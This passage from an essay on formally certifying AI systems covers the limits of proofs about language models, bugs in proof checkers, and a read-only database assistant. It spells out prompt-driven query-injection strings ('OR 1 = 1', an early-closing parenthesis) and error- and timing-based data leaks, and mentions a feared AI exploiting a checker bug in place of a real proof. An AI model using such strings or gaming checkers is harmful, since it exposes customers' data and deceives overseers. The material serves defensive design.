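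If an AI wrote an equally long proof about a language model, people could repeat the last three checks without understanding the argument. The first check would be harder. The Riemann hypothesis fits in a sentence: every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of 1/2. A statement that a model never gives instructions for a weapon would have to include the weights, arithmetic, decoding rule and permitted prompts, which are long but precise. It would also need a definition of "instructions for a weapon", and no library contains one that experts have agreed on.

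Mistakes about what a proof establishes already occur in mathematics, where definitions are much clearer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of 290 results with Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is presented as a full proof of a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that a computer had checked the code could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

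The programs that check proofs can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including in the small central program that Lean relies on to check proofs. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had seen no AI do this without being asked. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. It was one of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A developer could use the same tools to check a certificate about an AI system, so the risk of a faulty checker is now much easier to reduce than the risk of a bad specification.

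AI-written proofs should help most where people already know what they want to prove but the proof takes too much work. That includes proofs about filters, decoders and operating systems, and perhaps the proofs about small transformers that people now write by hand. AI can also write the verification software. Claude Code wrote most of Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people will have to spend more of their effort checking those.

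A better prover can also prove statements that people previously had to assume. In one example, the Alignment Research Center treats each whole number as an independent coin flip to estimate how evenly whole numbers divide between those with an even number of prime factors and those with an odd number. The Riemann hypothesis implies that, over long ranges, the imbalance is about as small as coin flips would make it. In November 2026, mathematicians could stop assuming this and cite a proof. Assumptions about trained networks might also be proved, if anyone can state them precisely.

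No prover can prove a false claim, such as the claim that a forbidden response has zero probability under plain softmax. If a model writes a banned string when a user asks it to, even a capable AI asked to prove that the model never writes it could only produce a counterexample, which would be useful to the developer but wouldn't be a guarantee.

Some true claims may also have no proof of practical length, as Feng and Stiller's co-NP result suggests, and a better prover would not help with those. Seventeen million lines is long for a mathematical proof, but far shorter than a list of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts. Nobody knows whether the useful claims about today's language models have short proofs.

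### An assistant that can only query a database

A narrow deployment shows how much one can certify by controlling what the model's output can do. Suppose a shop lets customers ask about their orders in plain English. A language model turns each question into a database query, an ordinary program runs the query, and the customer sees only the resulting table.

The shop can define a small query language that has no commands for changing data. A constrained decoder, or a program that rejects any other query, ensures that only queries in this language reach the database. If the database works as documented, this proves, without any assumptions about the language model, that no prompt can make the assistant alter or delete an order.

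Keeping customers' data separate takes more care. Suppose customer 4172 is logged in, and the model writes a condition c that selects some of the orders. The program could combine the two as

customer = 4172 AND c

An attacker might get the model to write this for c:

status = 'late' OR 1 = 1

Databases apply AND before OR, so they would read the whole condition as

(customer = 4172 AND status = 'late') OR 1 = 1

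This is true for every order, and the attacker would see all of them. The program should instead confirm that c is a complete condition by itself and put it in parentheses:

customer = 4172 AND (c)

Any order that satisfies this condition belongs to customer 4172, because both sides of an AND have to be true. This argument covers every possible c, and therefore every prompt and every model. Without the check that c is complete, an attacker could supply "1 = 1) OR (1 = 1", which closes the parenthesis early.

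Even if a proof correctly establishes which orders can appear in the table, information can leak in other ways. If c may contain a second query, an attacker can write a condition that returns their own orders only if some other customer has bought a certain product. The attacker can then tell whether someone has bought it by checking whether the table is empty. The shop can ban nested queries, but error messages can also leak information. Some databases may test c on other customers' orders before discarding them, so a condition that divides by "total − 500" could cause an error if anyone's order came to exactly 500. The specification therefore has to cover error messages, and perhaps response times.

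A larger company would need more complicated rules about who may see what. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses a language called Cedar for such rules. According to Lean's website, AWS wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, proved security properties of it, and tests the production software against it. The proofs apply to the Lean model. The tests provide evidence that the production software behaves the same way, but they could miss a difference.

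The query language also determines what the assistant can say. If it lets the model add a column of its own text to the table, the model can write anything there. Otherwise, the table can contain only stored data and the results of permitted calculations. But the customer could still see an insult if a stored product review contained one.

| Claim about the assistant | Can the shop certify it for every prompt? | Conditions or obstacle |
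|---|---|---|
| It never changes the data | Yes | The database and the checking program work as specified |
| The table never includes another customer's order | Yes | The login is genuine, and the records list the right owner for each order |
| Nobody learns anything about other customers' orders | Only for the channels in the specification | Errors, timing and other side effects can carry information |
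| The table never contains a listed string | Yes, with a filter | The list covers every spelling that matters |
| The query means what the customer meant | No | The English question has no agreed formal meaning |
| The information never contributes to harm | No | It depends on what people do with it |

A customer who asks which orders haven't arrived might get only those marked "late", not those still on their way. The shop could translate the query back into simple English and ask the customer to confirm it, as Astrogator does with its formal queries. This would catch some misunderstandings, but only if the customer notices the difference.

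The shop might also want the language model to read the table and write a friendlier reply. The certificates for the database would still hold, so the reply could not reveal an order that the model never received. But the model could misstate a delivery date, insult the customer or give dangerous advice about a product. To limit such replies, the shop would need the filters and probability bounds from the earlier sections, with all their restrictions.
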